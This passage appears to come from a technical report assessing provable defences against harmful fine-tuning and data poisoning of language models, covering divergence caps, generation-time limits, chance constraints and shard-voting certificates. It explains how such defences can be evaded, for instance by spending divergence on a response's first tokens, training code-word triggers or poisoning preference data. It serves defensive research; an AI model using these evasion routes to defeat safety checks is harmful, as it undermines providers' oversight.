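The eight attacks may also share an output direction despite their orthogonality. The inner product of two updates is $(B_i\cdot B_j)(A_i\cdot A_j)$, which is small whenever the two random vectors $A$ are nearly orthogonal. All eight could therefore have learned the same $B$, and so pushed the layer's output in the same direction. A defence that blocked that one output direction would then stop all of them, and in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns it would remove 4,096 weight directions at once.

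If a service limits the amount of fine-tuning, the attack's speed also matters. When $A$ is chosen at random and scaled to length 1, it captures on average 1/4,096 of the squared gradient, so the attack starts with a slope about 64 times smaller than the steepest one. Lu and colleagues show that such attacks can succeed, but not that they can do so within a tight limit on steps or distance, and they didn't test Safe LoRA or AsFT.

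In another experiment, they trained a model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on weight distance. At step 60 the model was 0.90 from its starting point and answered 8% of harmful requests harmfully. By step 600 it answered 73% harmfully, although its distance was 0.88. Training on an ordinary sentiment task moved the weights by more than 2, so a distance cap loose enough for that task would also have allowed the harmful result. That result depended on where the weights went within the permitted distance.

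### Re-computing the directions during training

A provider could instead recompute the sensitive directions after every step, which in theory answers the objection about drift. Let $q=\nabla\Delta u(\theta)$ be the gradient of the safety loss at the current weights. If every step is orthogonal to the current $q$, the safety loss doesn't change to first order, however much the sensitive directions have changed since training began. Removing one direction is enough to protect a single average loss, but a separate guarantee for each prompt requires removing one direction per prompt.

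Real steps have a finite length, so some loss still accumulates. If the curvature of the safety loss never exceeds $K$ and no step is longer than $s$, then after $T$ steps

$$\Delta u\ \le\ \tfrac12\,K\,s^2\,T.$$

This is an upper bound, unlike the fourth-power result. With $K=100$, 1,000 steps of length 0.001 would reduce safety by at most 0.05 nats. Covering the same total distance in twice as many steps halves this limit. But the provider must prove the value of $K$ for the whole region that training can reach, which is hard for a transformer for the same reasons that proving the Lipschitz constants is. The provider must also compute the safety gradient exactly at every step, and apply the projection after Adam has rescaled the update.

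Re-computing only partly answers the objection about undefended directions. On the prompts that define the safety loss, every route through weight space to a harmful answer has to lower the probability of the safe responses, and the projection blocks that change whichever weights cause it. The optimizer can still change the answers to requests that the safety set doesn't represent.

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a frozen layer that blocks gradients from training examples whose internal representations resemble known harmful ones, which avoids having to choose weight directions. They report experimental protection against about 100 harmful examples but prove no limit on the resulting harm. Lu and colleagues instead penalise changes in the final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its next-token scores, on a few harmful prompts. With eight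 such prompts, the average harmful-response rate after fine-tuning on mixed data was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% without the penalty. This method also has no guarantee, but it acts much closer to the model's output, where the number of routes through the weights no longer matters.

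## Limiting the change in outputs instead of weights

A penalty on the final hidden state acts one step before the model's output. A provider can also limit the change in the output distribution, which skips the first two links in the chain from budget to harm. The provider still has to find a way to enforce this limit on divergence and convert it into a limit on the probability of a harmful response.

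### From divergence to the probability of harm

Take a single prompt that the original model answers harmfully with probability $q$ and the tuned model with probability $h$. The data-processing inequality states that sorting outcomes into groups can't increase the divergence between two distributions. Sorting all possible responses into harmful and harmless ones gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})\ \ge\ h\ln\frac hq+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-q}.$$

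If the left side is at most ε, the right side is too, so $h$ can't exceed the largest value that keeps the right side at or below ε. The inequality holds for any definition of harm that depends only on the prompt and the response. If the original model comes first in the KL divergence, $h$ and $q$ swap places on the right.

Max-divergence is the largest log-ratio, over all responses, of the tuned model's probability to the original model's. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, the tuned model gives every response at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its original probability. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses gives $h\le e^\varepsilon q$.

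The table shows the resulting limits on $h$ for a prompt that the original model answers harmfully one time in a million.

| Quantity limited, for the whole response | Limit of 0.1 nats | Limit of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, tuned model first | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| KL divergence, original model first | 9.5% | 63% |
| Max-divergence | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million |

The KL limits are weak because KL divergence is an average, and no better proof could tighten them. Suppose the tuned model differs from the original only in giving 1.2% of its answers from the harmful group. Each harmful answer is then about 12,000 times as likely as before, a log-ratio of 9.4 nats. But the average gives this log-ratio a weight of only 1.2%, so the total divergence is 0.1 nats.

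When the original model comes first in the divergence, harmful answers have a weight of one in a million, so an increase in their probability adds almost nothing to it. The divergence reflects only the probability that harmless answers have lost, and the limit on the probability of a harmful response is about $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$. Springer and colleagues measured safety loss with the original model first. The 0.05-nat limit on that loss that a provider could guarantee by recomputing the sensitive directions at every step would therefore still allow a harmful-response probability of 4.9%.

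A safer original model hardly lowers the KL limits. If the original model answered the prompt harmfully only once in a billion times, the limit for a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, with the tuned model as the first argument, would fall from 1.2% to 0.7%, while the max-divergence limit would fall a thousandfold.

KL limits are more useful for behaviour that is already fairly common. They also apply to averages over a list of prompts. Because KL divergence is jointly convex, the divergence between the two models' average harm probabilities is no greater than the models' average divergence over the list. If the original model answers 1% of the prompts harmfully and the average divergence is at most 0.1 nats, the tuned model's harmful-response rate is at most 8%.

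### Near access-freeness

The max-divergence argument comes from research on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to prove that a model trained on copyrighted works would rarely reproduce them. For each protected work, they compare the model with a safe model trained without access to that work. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most $k$ bits (about $0.69k$ nats).

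With max-divergence as the measure, the probability of any event is at most $2^k$ times its probability under the safe model. With KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues need an extra assumption, that the log-ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability δ. The bound is then

$$p(E)\ \le\ 2^{(1+\epsilon)k}\,p_{\text{safe}}(E)+\delta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted relative deviation from the average. The tuned model described above shows what δ can hide. Its log-ratio is far above the average in exactly the 1.2% of cases where the answer is harmful, so δ is at least 1.2% and the bound is no better than the one in the table.

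A fine-tuning provider can apply the same mathematics by replacing the safe model with the original model and the copy with a harmful response, but the resulting bound is much less useful. In an experiment on small images, Vyas and colleagues guaranteed a max-divergence of at most 501 bits. This allows an image's probability to increase by a factor of up to $2^{501}$, but the guarantee may still be informative because they estimate that a safe model would produce a given image by accident with a probability of around $2^{-7680}$. Harmful answers to a request can take many forms, so their combined probability is much higher than that of one exact text. If the original model gives a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, a limit of about 20 bits (13.8 nats) guarantees nothing, because it allows that probability to rise to 1.

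Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition gives no guarantee when a user sends many prompts. A user might likewise split a dangerous task into twenty innocent-looking questions. If each answer may diverge by 1 nat, the twenty together may diverge by 20 nats. The bound stops limiting the probability of a one-in-a-million event at 13.8 nats.

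### Averages over ordinary prompts

A cap on the average divergence over a customer's traffic has the weakness noted earlier for averages in general: it can allow a large change on rare requests. To raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one half, a tuned model needs a KL divergence on that prompt of

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}}\ \approx\ 6.2\ \text{nats}.$$

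If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind and the model behaves as before on the rest, the average rises by 0.0006 nats. If a provider capped the average at 0.1 nats, this would be less than 1% of the cap.

Replacing KL with max-divergence doesn't help if the provider still averages over prompts. The same change has a max-divergence of about 13.1 nats but adds only 0.0013 nats to the average.

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its mean. If the mean is μ, at most a share μ/τ of cases can reach τ, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above μ. Suppose a provider limits the mean KL divergence to 0.1 nats on a list of harmful requests. At most 1.6% of those requests can then reach 6.2 nats. If the provider applies the same limit to general traffic instead, at most 1.6% of that traffic can reach 6.2 nats, but the dangerous prompts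 make up only 0.01% of it, so all of them could be within that 1.6%.

### The first few tokens

Averaging over the tokens of a response hides harm in much the same way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after safety training, and reports that the training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Once a model has begun by agreeing, the rest of its answer may be close to what it would have written without safety training.

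A fine-tune can therefore use all of its 6.2 nats on the opening. Over a 300-token answer, this averages about 0.02 nats per token, even though the model now complies half the time. Vyas and colleagues measured a larger average divergence between harmless models. They trained two 350-million-weight language models on separate parts of the same web text and combined them into one, which differed from its two sources by an average of 0.058 bits (0.04 nats) per token. A provider watching the average divergence per token might easily mistake a broken refusal for ordinary variation.

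This suggests putting the tightest limits at the start of the response. The 2024 paper uses a fine-tuning loss designed to limit changes to the model's probabilities at the early positions, which makes its safety training harder to circumvent. But a tight limit on the opening can't replace a limit on the whole response. If the original model begins with a refusal, a cap on the first five tokens guarantees that the tuned model usually does too, but from the sixth token on it can add "but here is how it works" and continue.

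A developer can also train the original model to keep resisting later into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models were also better at withstanding attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer. For a provider that caps divergence, this kind of training reduces $q$, which a max-divergence cap multiplies.

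### Penalties, tests and limits during generation

A training penalty is the easiest way to discourage divergence. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust its strength to the data. At each step they minimise

$$(1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta_t$ rises when a safety critic rates the current examples as risky. One version of the critic is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it generates any text. The other is a separate language model that judges the finished answers.

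Goel and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to about 97% in every model. With the adaptive penalty, the rate ended between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the range of 0.3% to 8.7% before fine-tuning.

These are good results against openly harmful data, but this penalty, like OpenAI's beta setting, doesn't cap the change in outputs. The method also measures divergence on the customer's prompts, so if those contain no harmful requests, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in the model's answers to such requests. The critic may also miss training examples that damage safety without looking harmful, such as the riskiest Dolly subsets that Wang and colleagues found. Alssum and colleagues' best method avoids part of this problem by keeping the original outputs on a separate set of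 safety examples.

A provider could instead estimate the KL divergence on a list of prompts by sampling the finished model's responses to each prompt and averaging the log-ratios, with the usual finite-sample corrections. The estimate is unreliable when the divergence comes from rare responses. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The problem is worse for max-divergence, because the maximum is taken over every possible response, including those that neither model is likely to produce in a test. The provider could also have a judge score the sampled responses, which bounds the harmful-response rate on those prompts without estimating divergence.

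Only a limit applied during generation can be proved to hold for every prompt. The provider computes the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give each answer, and changes the distribution that the user's answer is sampled from. The proof needs no assumptions about the training data, the optimizer or the weights. But the provider must host the model, because a customer with the weights could run them without the limit.

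Vyas and colleagues' simplest algorithm draws a complete answer $y$ from the unrestricted model and accepts it if its log-ratio to the safe model is at most $k$. Otherwise it draws again. If a share ν of draws pass, the final distribution satisfies

$$p_{\text{final}}(y)\ \le\ \frac{e^k}{\nu}\,p_{\text{safe}}(y)$$

with $k$ in nats. With $k=1$ and ν = 0.9, a one-in-a-million harmful answer rises to at most 3.0 in a million. If only one draw in 1,000 passes, the limit rises to 0.27%, and the service needs about 1,000 attempts per answer.

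The service can remove the dependence on ν by returning an answer from the original model when a draw fails, instead of drawing again. Every answer then comes either from the tuned model, with at most $e^k$ times its probability under the original model, or from the original model. The harm probability is therefore at most $(e^k+1)q$, which is 3.7 in a million for $k=1$, however rarely the tuned model's answers pass.

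He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply the limit at every token. They also designed their method to prevent copying, so they combine a "risky" model trained on mixed data with a safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step the method finds the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's is at most $k_t$. The answer is a weighted geometric mean,

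$$p_t^*\ \propto\ p_{\text{safe}}^{\,w}\;p_{\text{risky}}^{\,1-w},$$

and the algorithm finds the smallest weight $w$ that meets the limit. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the per-token limits add up to a limit on the whole response. The method can save allowance that it doesn't use on easy tokens and spend it later.

He and colleagues also prove a version for max-divergence, which a provider worried about rare harms would need. At the same level of protection, it produced more fluent but less accurate text than the KL version.

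Other methods combine models or filters during generation. *C-SafeGen* (2026) steers generation with a guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and computes high-probability upper limits on the remaining risk. According to the paper, earlier methods of adjusting token choices had no such guarantee. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proves results for a sampler that stays close to a safe distribution on each prompt and may decline to answer.

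### What a generation cap leaves for the customer

A proved cap restricts the changes a customer wants as well as the harmful ones. Suppose a customer wants a form of answer that the original model gives with probability $w$. Making that form almost certain requires a max-divergence of at least $\ln(1/w)$. The limit on the probability of harm for the same prompt then becomes $q/w$, where $q$ is the original model's probability of answering harmfully. If the original model uses the wanted format once in 1,000 answers and answers harmfully once in a million, the guarantee only limits the probability of a harmful answer to 0.1%. If the wanted behaviour was originally as rare as the harmful one, no guarantee remains.

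The trade-off is worse for long answers. A total allowance of 1 nat, spread evenly over 300 tokens, lets no token's probability rise by more than about 0.3% at any step. He and colleagues tested allowances between 0.1 and 20 nats per token on texts of 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total. If the safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the bound becomes vacuous at 13.8 nats, which is below even the smallest of these totals. The bound is more meaningful for copying. If a safe model gives each token of a novel a probability of 5%, its probability of reproducing 200 tokens by accident is about $e^{-600}$, so the bound becomes vacuous only at about 600 nats.

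In the experiments, the method preserved much of the risky model's usefulness. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, He and colleagues looked for settings that removed at least three quarters of the excess copying. At the best of these settings, 53% of the factual claims in generated biographies had support, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. These results concern measured copying, and the proved limit explains little about them at the larger allowances.

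Generation took only about 1.1 times as long, because the safe model was small. But a fine-tuning provider would have to run an original model as large as the tuned one. In the same study, a comparison method that ran the 70-billion-parameter model twice per token took twice as long.

A provider can avoid much of the conflict by using different caps for different prompts. Customers mostly want changes on their own tasks, while the guarantee matters on dangerous requests. In the simplest version, a classifier sends every request it flags as dangerous to the original model, and the tuned model answers the rest. The divergence on flagged requests is then zero, so the harm probability stays at $q$. But the classifier has to recognise the dangerous requests, and a customer could train the tuned model to give harmful answers to harmless-looking code words. The proof covers only flagged requests,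 so it sets no limit on harm from the others.

### Constraints on measured safety loss

Other methods limit the loss on a set of safety examples during training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse two versions of this idea in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. (They are not the group that computed the smoothing bound for Qwen2.5-7B.) They define the safety gap $G_s$ as the average KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $p$ is an ideal distribution of safe responses and $q$ is the tuned model's distribution. If ideal responses are never harmful, a gap of 0.1 nats allows a harmful-response rate of up to 9.5%, as in the table above.

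In one version, the provider no longer has the original safety data and uses a substitute. It minimises the customer's training loss plus λ times the loss on the substitute data. Written out with the constants from the proof, the safety gap is at most

$$\frac{2C}{\lambda}+4C\,(T_x+T_y)+K_y.$$

$T_x$ and $T_y$ are the differences between the real and substitute safety data in their prompts and responses, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. $K_y$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of responses. The constant $C$ limits how negative the log-probability of any response can be. (The published assumption limits log-probabilities only from above, which is always true of probabilities and isn't enough for the proof.)

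The bound correctly implies that substitute data should resemble the original data, but it is vacuous as a certificate because $C$ must be very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of 10<sup>-500</sup> or less. $C$ is therefore at least 1,151. Even with perfect substitute data, the bound is about 2,600 nats at λ = 0.9, the highest value in the paper's trade-off experiments. Reducing it to 0.1 nats would require λ to be about 23,000.

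A second theorem limits what the customer loses. The tuned model's loss on the customer's task exceeds the best possible by at most

$$\lambda\sum_{x}\hat D(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big),$$

where the sum runs over prompts that appear in both the safety data and the customer's data. $\hat D(x)$ is a prompt's share of the safety data, and $\hat\mu$ and $\mu_f$ are the responses that the safety data and the customer want. If the two sets have no prompts in common, the limit is zero and the customer loses nothing.

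That conclusion holds only if the model can give the customer's answers on the customer's prompts and safe answers everywhere else, and if training finds the exact optimum. Real fine-tuning meets neither condition. Fine-tuning on ordinary data has damaged refusals in many cases, which shows that training on one set of prompts changes the answers to others.

In the other version, the provider keeps the weights within a distance $R$ of their original values. Chen and colleagues assume that the average log-probability of the safe responses has a Lipschitz constant $L$ in that region, so the safety gap can grow by at most $LR$. This Lipschitz assumption is the second link of the chain, and the paper doesn't compute $L$ for any model.

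They also show that the customer's loss falls by at least $\|g\|^2/(2M)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the customer's loss at the original weights and $M$ limits how fast that gradient changes. The proof uses a step of length $\|g\|/M$, so the result holds only if $R$ is at least that large. For a smaller $R$, the same argument guarantees that the loss falls by at least $R\|g\|-MR^2/2$. At the radius of 0.0038 certified for Qwen2.5-7B and a gradient of length 1, this guaranteed reduction is at most 0.0038 nats.

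All four theorems give upper limits on what the provider or the customer might lose. Proving the fundamental trade-off claimed in the title would also require a lower limit, showing that no method can avoid some combined loss.

The experiments support the qualitative predictions. Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on Orca, a set of general instructions that stood in for safety data, and then fine-tuned it on other datasets. Substitute data preserved the original behaviour better when its answers came from GPT-4, which had also written Orca's answers, than when an older model answered the same prompts. Programming data, which overlapped least with Orca, conflicted least with it. Limiting weight distance preserved the original behaviour well but left less room for learning the new task. The experiments measured loss on general instructions and did not count harmful responses.

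### Limiting the share of damaged examples

Unlike KL divergence, the change in safety loss on a single example can be negative. Markov's inequality therefore doesn't apply to the average change, which can be zero when improvements on easy requests cancel severe damage on a few others.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) therefore limits how many examples may get worse. For safety example $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the drop in the log-probability of the desired safe response since fine-tuning began. The paper's chance constraint allows $\Delta_i$ to exceed a threshold τ for at most a share α of the examples. The experiments use α = 5% and τ = 0.1.

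Counting examples above a threshold gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a smooth quantity that is never smaller. For each example it is $\max(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0)$, with β = 10. At these settings βτ is exactly 1, and the constraint simplifies to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\Delta_i,\,0)\ \le\ 0.005.$$

This is still a limit on a mean, but a better one because improvements no longer offset damage. With the mean limited to μ = 0.005 and a threshold of τ = 0.1, Markov's inequality gives the promised guarantee that at most μ/τ = 5% of examples exceed the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that limiting a mean to μ allows any share of examples smaller than μ/τ to exceed τ, so their own method permits almost 5% to do so at these settings.

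The method first computes the ordinary fine-tuning step. If that step would use up the remaining allowance too quickly, the method adds the smallest correction along the constraint's gradient that prevents this. With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, a model that starts within the limit provably stays there. Real training estimates the gradients from small batches and takes finite steps, so it can cross the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety buffer to make this less likely, but even with the buffer there is no proof that the model stays within the limit.

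Even if the constraint held exactly, it would not limit the probability of harm. The desired response to each request is a single text from a public dataset, and a model might give that exact wording a probability of only $e^{-30}$. The tuned model could keep this probability unchanged while moving almost all the remaining probability from other refusals to harmful answers. A certificate would need to limit the total probability of all safe responses, or the divergence of the whole distribution.

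In experiments, the method held harmfulness steady under a severe attack. Entesari and Fazlyab first gave three models extra safety training and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, for 20 epochs. The table shows the results when the other half were school maths problems. A classifier measured the harmful-response rates on 700 requests, and the fine-tuned figures are averages over three runs.

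| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, harmful responses | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, maths accuracy | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harmful responses | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, maths accuracy | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful responses | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths accuracy | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

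With the constraint, the smallest model reached less than half the maths accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieved, although accuracy varied widely between runs. AsFT and Safe LoRA kept its harmful-response rate about as low but left its maths accuracy near 14%, lower than before fine-tuning. On an easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the constraint lowered the same model's accuracy by less than 2 points. Its harmful-response rate on this task rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%.

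A serious limitation is that the constraint measures damage relative to the model's starting point, so a model that meets it can still answer most harmful requests. By this classifier's count, the models already gave harmful answers to between 35% and 79% of the requests before the attack. The extra safety training had raised the rate from 43.4% to 54.6% in the larger Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama.

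## Limiting the number of harmful training examples

A budget can also limit the number of bad training examples. Suppose $k$ examples in a dataset are untrustworthy, but nobody knows which ones. Planting bad examples in a training set is called data poisoning, and a poisoning certificate proves that no choice of those $k$ examples could have changed a specified output of the trained model. The certificate doesn't require a limit on weight distance or output divergence, but it does require a mostly clean dataset for comparison.

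### Voting among models trained on separate shards

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives the simplest such certificate. The method splits the training data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each shard and outputs the answer with the most votes. Each example belongs to one shard, so adding or deleting an example affects only one model. The rule that assigns examples to shards must depend only on the example itself, for instance on a hash of its text, because otherwise adding one example could change the shard assignments of all the others.

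The proof assumes the worst about any affected model, namely that a single bad example lets the attacker choose its vote. With $k$ bad examples, the attacker controls at most $k$ votes. Each of these can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the answer can't change as long as

$$V_1-V_2\ \ge\ 2k+1.$$

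Suppose 15 of 20 models begin their response to a dangerous request with "Sorry" and the other five with "Sure". Four bad examples could narrow the vote to 11–9, and a fifth could produce a tie, so the certificate covers four. If all 20 models begin with "Sorry", the certificate covers nine, because a tenth bad example could make the vote 10–10. An ensemble of 20 models therefore can't certify more than nine bad examples, however large the dataset is.

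A provider can compute the certificate from a dataset that is already contaminated. If the dataset contains $k$ bad examples, deleting them leaves only clean data, so an answer certified against $k$ deletions is the one an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also covers hidden triggers, if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. The models vote on the prompt with the trigger in it, so the certificate applies to that prompt.

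With more shards, the certificate can cover more bad examples, but each model has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee with a refinement called Finite Aggregation, in which each example contributes to several models in a planned pattern.

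### Stability and validity of generated text

Applying this to text is harder because each token becomes part of the prompt for the next. A certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine are unchanged. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the ensemble vote on one token at a time and certifies the tokens in order. A passage can then withstand only as many bad examples as its least robust token can.

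A response is stable if $k$ bad examples can't change any of its tokens, and valid if they can't make the ensemble produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Stability is often stricter than necessary, since a model may refuse in many different words.

Suppose the 20 models cast eight votes for "Sorry" as the first token, seven for "I", four for "Unfortunately" and one for "Sure". One bad example could move a vote from "Sorry" to "I" and change the winner, so the token has no certified stability. But all three leading tokens begin refusals, and to make "Sure" win, the attacker has to take votes from both "Sorry" and "I". Four bad examples could raise "Sure" to only five votes, and either "Sorry" or "I" would still have at least six. Five could raise "Sure" to six votes and leave "Sorry" and "I" with five each. The validity certificate therefore covers four bad examples.

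Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, performs this calculation for any vote count. However, the published formula mistakenly counts all the votes the harmful token ends up with, including those it had at the start. If a refusal leads 12–8, three bad examples are enough to reverse the result, but the formula gives at least eight. The formula is correct only when no model initially votes for the harmful token. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity results below are too high.

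### Certified lengths for preference data

The main experiment uses direct preference optimization. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards. On each shard, they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of three open models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters (OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B). The certificates cover only this preference data and assume that the starting model is clean.

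The table gives the range over the three models. The stability results use a run-off, in which the ensemble votes again between the two leading tokens. For validity, the forbidden text is the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answer. The validity length is the last position at which the attacker provably can't make the model produce the next token of that text, even if the model has already produced all the tokens before it.

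| Bad examples | Prompts with a stable first token | Stable tokens, average | Validity length, single prompts | Validity length, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.0–8.3 | 20–25 | 26–27 |
| 3 | 99–100% | 5.9–7.7 | 19–24 | 25–26 |
| 5 | 91–96% | 3.2–4.5 | 18–22 | 24–25 |
| 7 | 73–85% | 1.7–2.7 | 13–15 | 23–24 |
| 9 | 42–62% | 0.8–1.3 | 8–9 | 21–23 |

Without the run-off, stability was much lower. With nine bad examples, Gemma2-2B's first token was stable for only 9.6% of prompts.

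The last column uses what Ghitu and Wicker call a multi-turn certificate. An attacker who wants to corrupt a whole conversation has to choose one set of shards for all of its turns, and the best set for one turn may not be the best for another. The certificate therefore limits how many prompts in a batch the attacker can corrupt at once. It doesn't identify those prompts, so it can't guarantee that any particular answer is uncorrupted.

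This method improved stability only modestly over plain voting, adding about 1.2 stable tokens when there was one bad example and almost none when there were nine. It reportedly improved validity much more. With nine bad examples, the share of prompts for which Gemma2-2B had a certified first token rose from 26% to 95.5%.

The 95.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the results for single prompts. An attacker who controls nine shards gives the harmful token at least nine of the 20 votes on every prompt in the batch. The harmful token then loses only if another token gets at least nine of the remaining 11 votes. For 34% of Gemma2-2B's prompts, the single-prompt certificate fails with seven bad examples. Nine shards chosen at random would corrupt at least 58% of those prompts on average, so at most about 80% of all prompts could remain uncorrupted (this report's calculation).

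A reversed condition in the printed optimization problem may explain the large gain in validity. The attacker can use only shards that already vote for the harmful token, but according to the accompanying proof, those are the shards that can't be exploited. If the code has the same reversal, the attacker it models is almost powerless. The gain needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### What a few certified tokens cover

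Eight stable tokens might cover the opening of a refusal, but the attacker may still be able to change everything after it, as with a divergence cap on the first few tokens. With nine bad examples, only about one token is stable.

A longer validity length doesn't solve this problem, because it rules out only one exact text, and many others could convey the same dangerous instructions. For the first token, a provider could list the acceptable openings and certify that the model can't output any other. But later in the answer, there are far too many acceptable continuations to list.

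Validity is more useful when there are few possible outputs. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained an agent to choose among 150 software tools and treated every valid call except the chosen one as forbidden. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards and trained OLMo-2-1B on each. The median certificate covered 249 bad examples (0.5% of the data), close to the maximum for 500 shards.

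The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A certified choice can still be wrong, since the certificate guarantees only that a few bad examples didn't cause it. Ghitu and Wicker didn't compare the ensemble with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much sharding reduces accuracy.

Training all 500 adapters took less than two hours on one GPU, but generating a response took 150 seconds when the models ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. The models could run in parallel on enough hardware, but this would cost correspondingly more. Adapting only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, because the models share the earlier layers' computation, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples. Voting on five-token phrases instead of single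 tokens also reduces the computation needed to certify validity.

Small shards can make certificates look better for a reason customers wouldn't welcome. Ghitu and Wicker found that later phrases were sometimes easier to certify because the models had started giving the same standard refusal. More shards make this more likely, since each model learns from less data.

Voting also helped against an attack that exceeded the certified budget. The attack poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen person, company or topic after a trigger. Its success rate was between 1% and 49% for single models and at most 5.7% for the ensembles. Each ensemble member trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000, so some of the improvement may come from learning less overall, including the trigger.

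### Differential privacy and groups of examples

Differential privacy limits each example's influence by adding noise during the training of a single model. Its original purpose was to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) studied it as a defence against poisoning. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any event $E$,

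$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

The event might be that the trained model answers a certain request harmfully. If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the max-divergence between the two distributions of training outcomes to ε. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to every update.

To cover $k$ bad examples, remove them one at a time. Let $p_0$ be the probability of the event after training on the clean remainder and $p_j$ the probability with $j$ bad examples included. Applying the definition twice gives

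$$p_2\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}(e^{\varepsilon}p_0+\delta)+\delta\ =\ e^{2\varepsilon}p_0+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

Each further example multiplies the whole bound by $e^\varepsilon$ and adds another δ. After $k$ examples, the δ terms form a geometric series, which gives the group bound stated in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022):

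$$p_k\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta.$$

The table shows the limits for ε = 1 and an event whose probability was originally one in a million (calculated here).

| Bad examples | Limit with δ = 0.00000001 | Limit with δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 13 in a million |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 15% |
| 13 | 44% | vacuous |
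| 14 | vacuous | vacuous |

For ten examples, the first term is multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the second is about 12,800 times δ. A δ that looks negligible for one example can therefore dominate the bound for ten.

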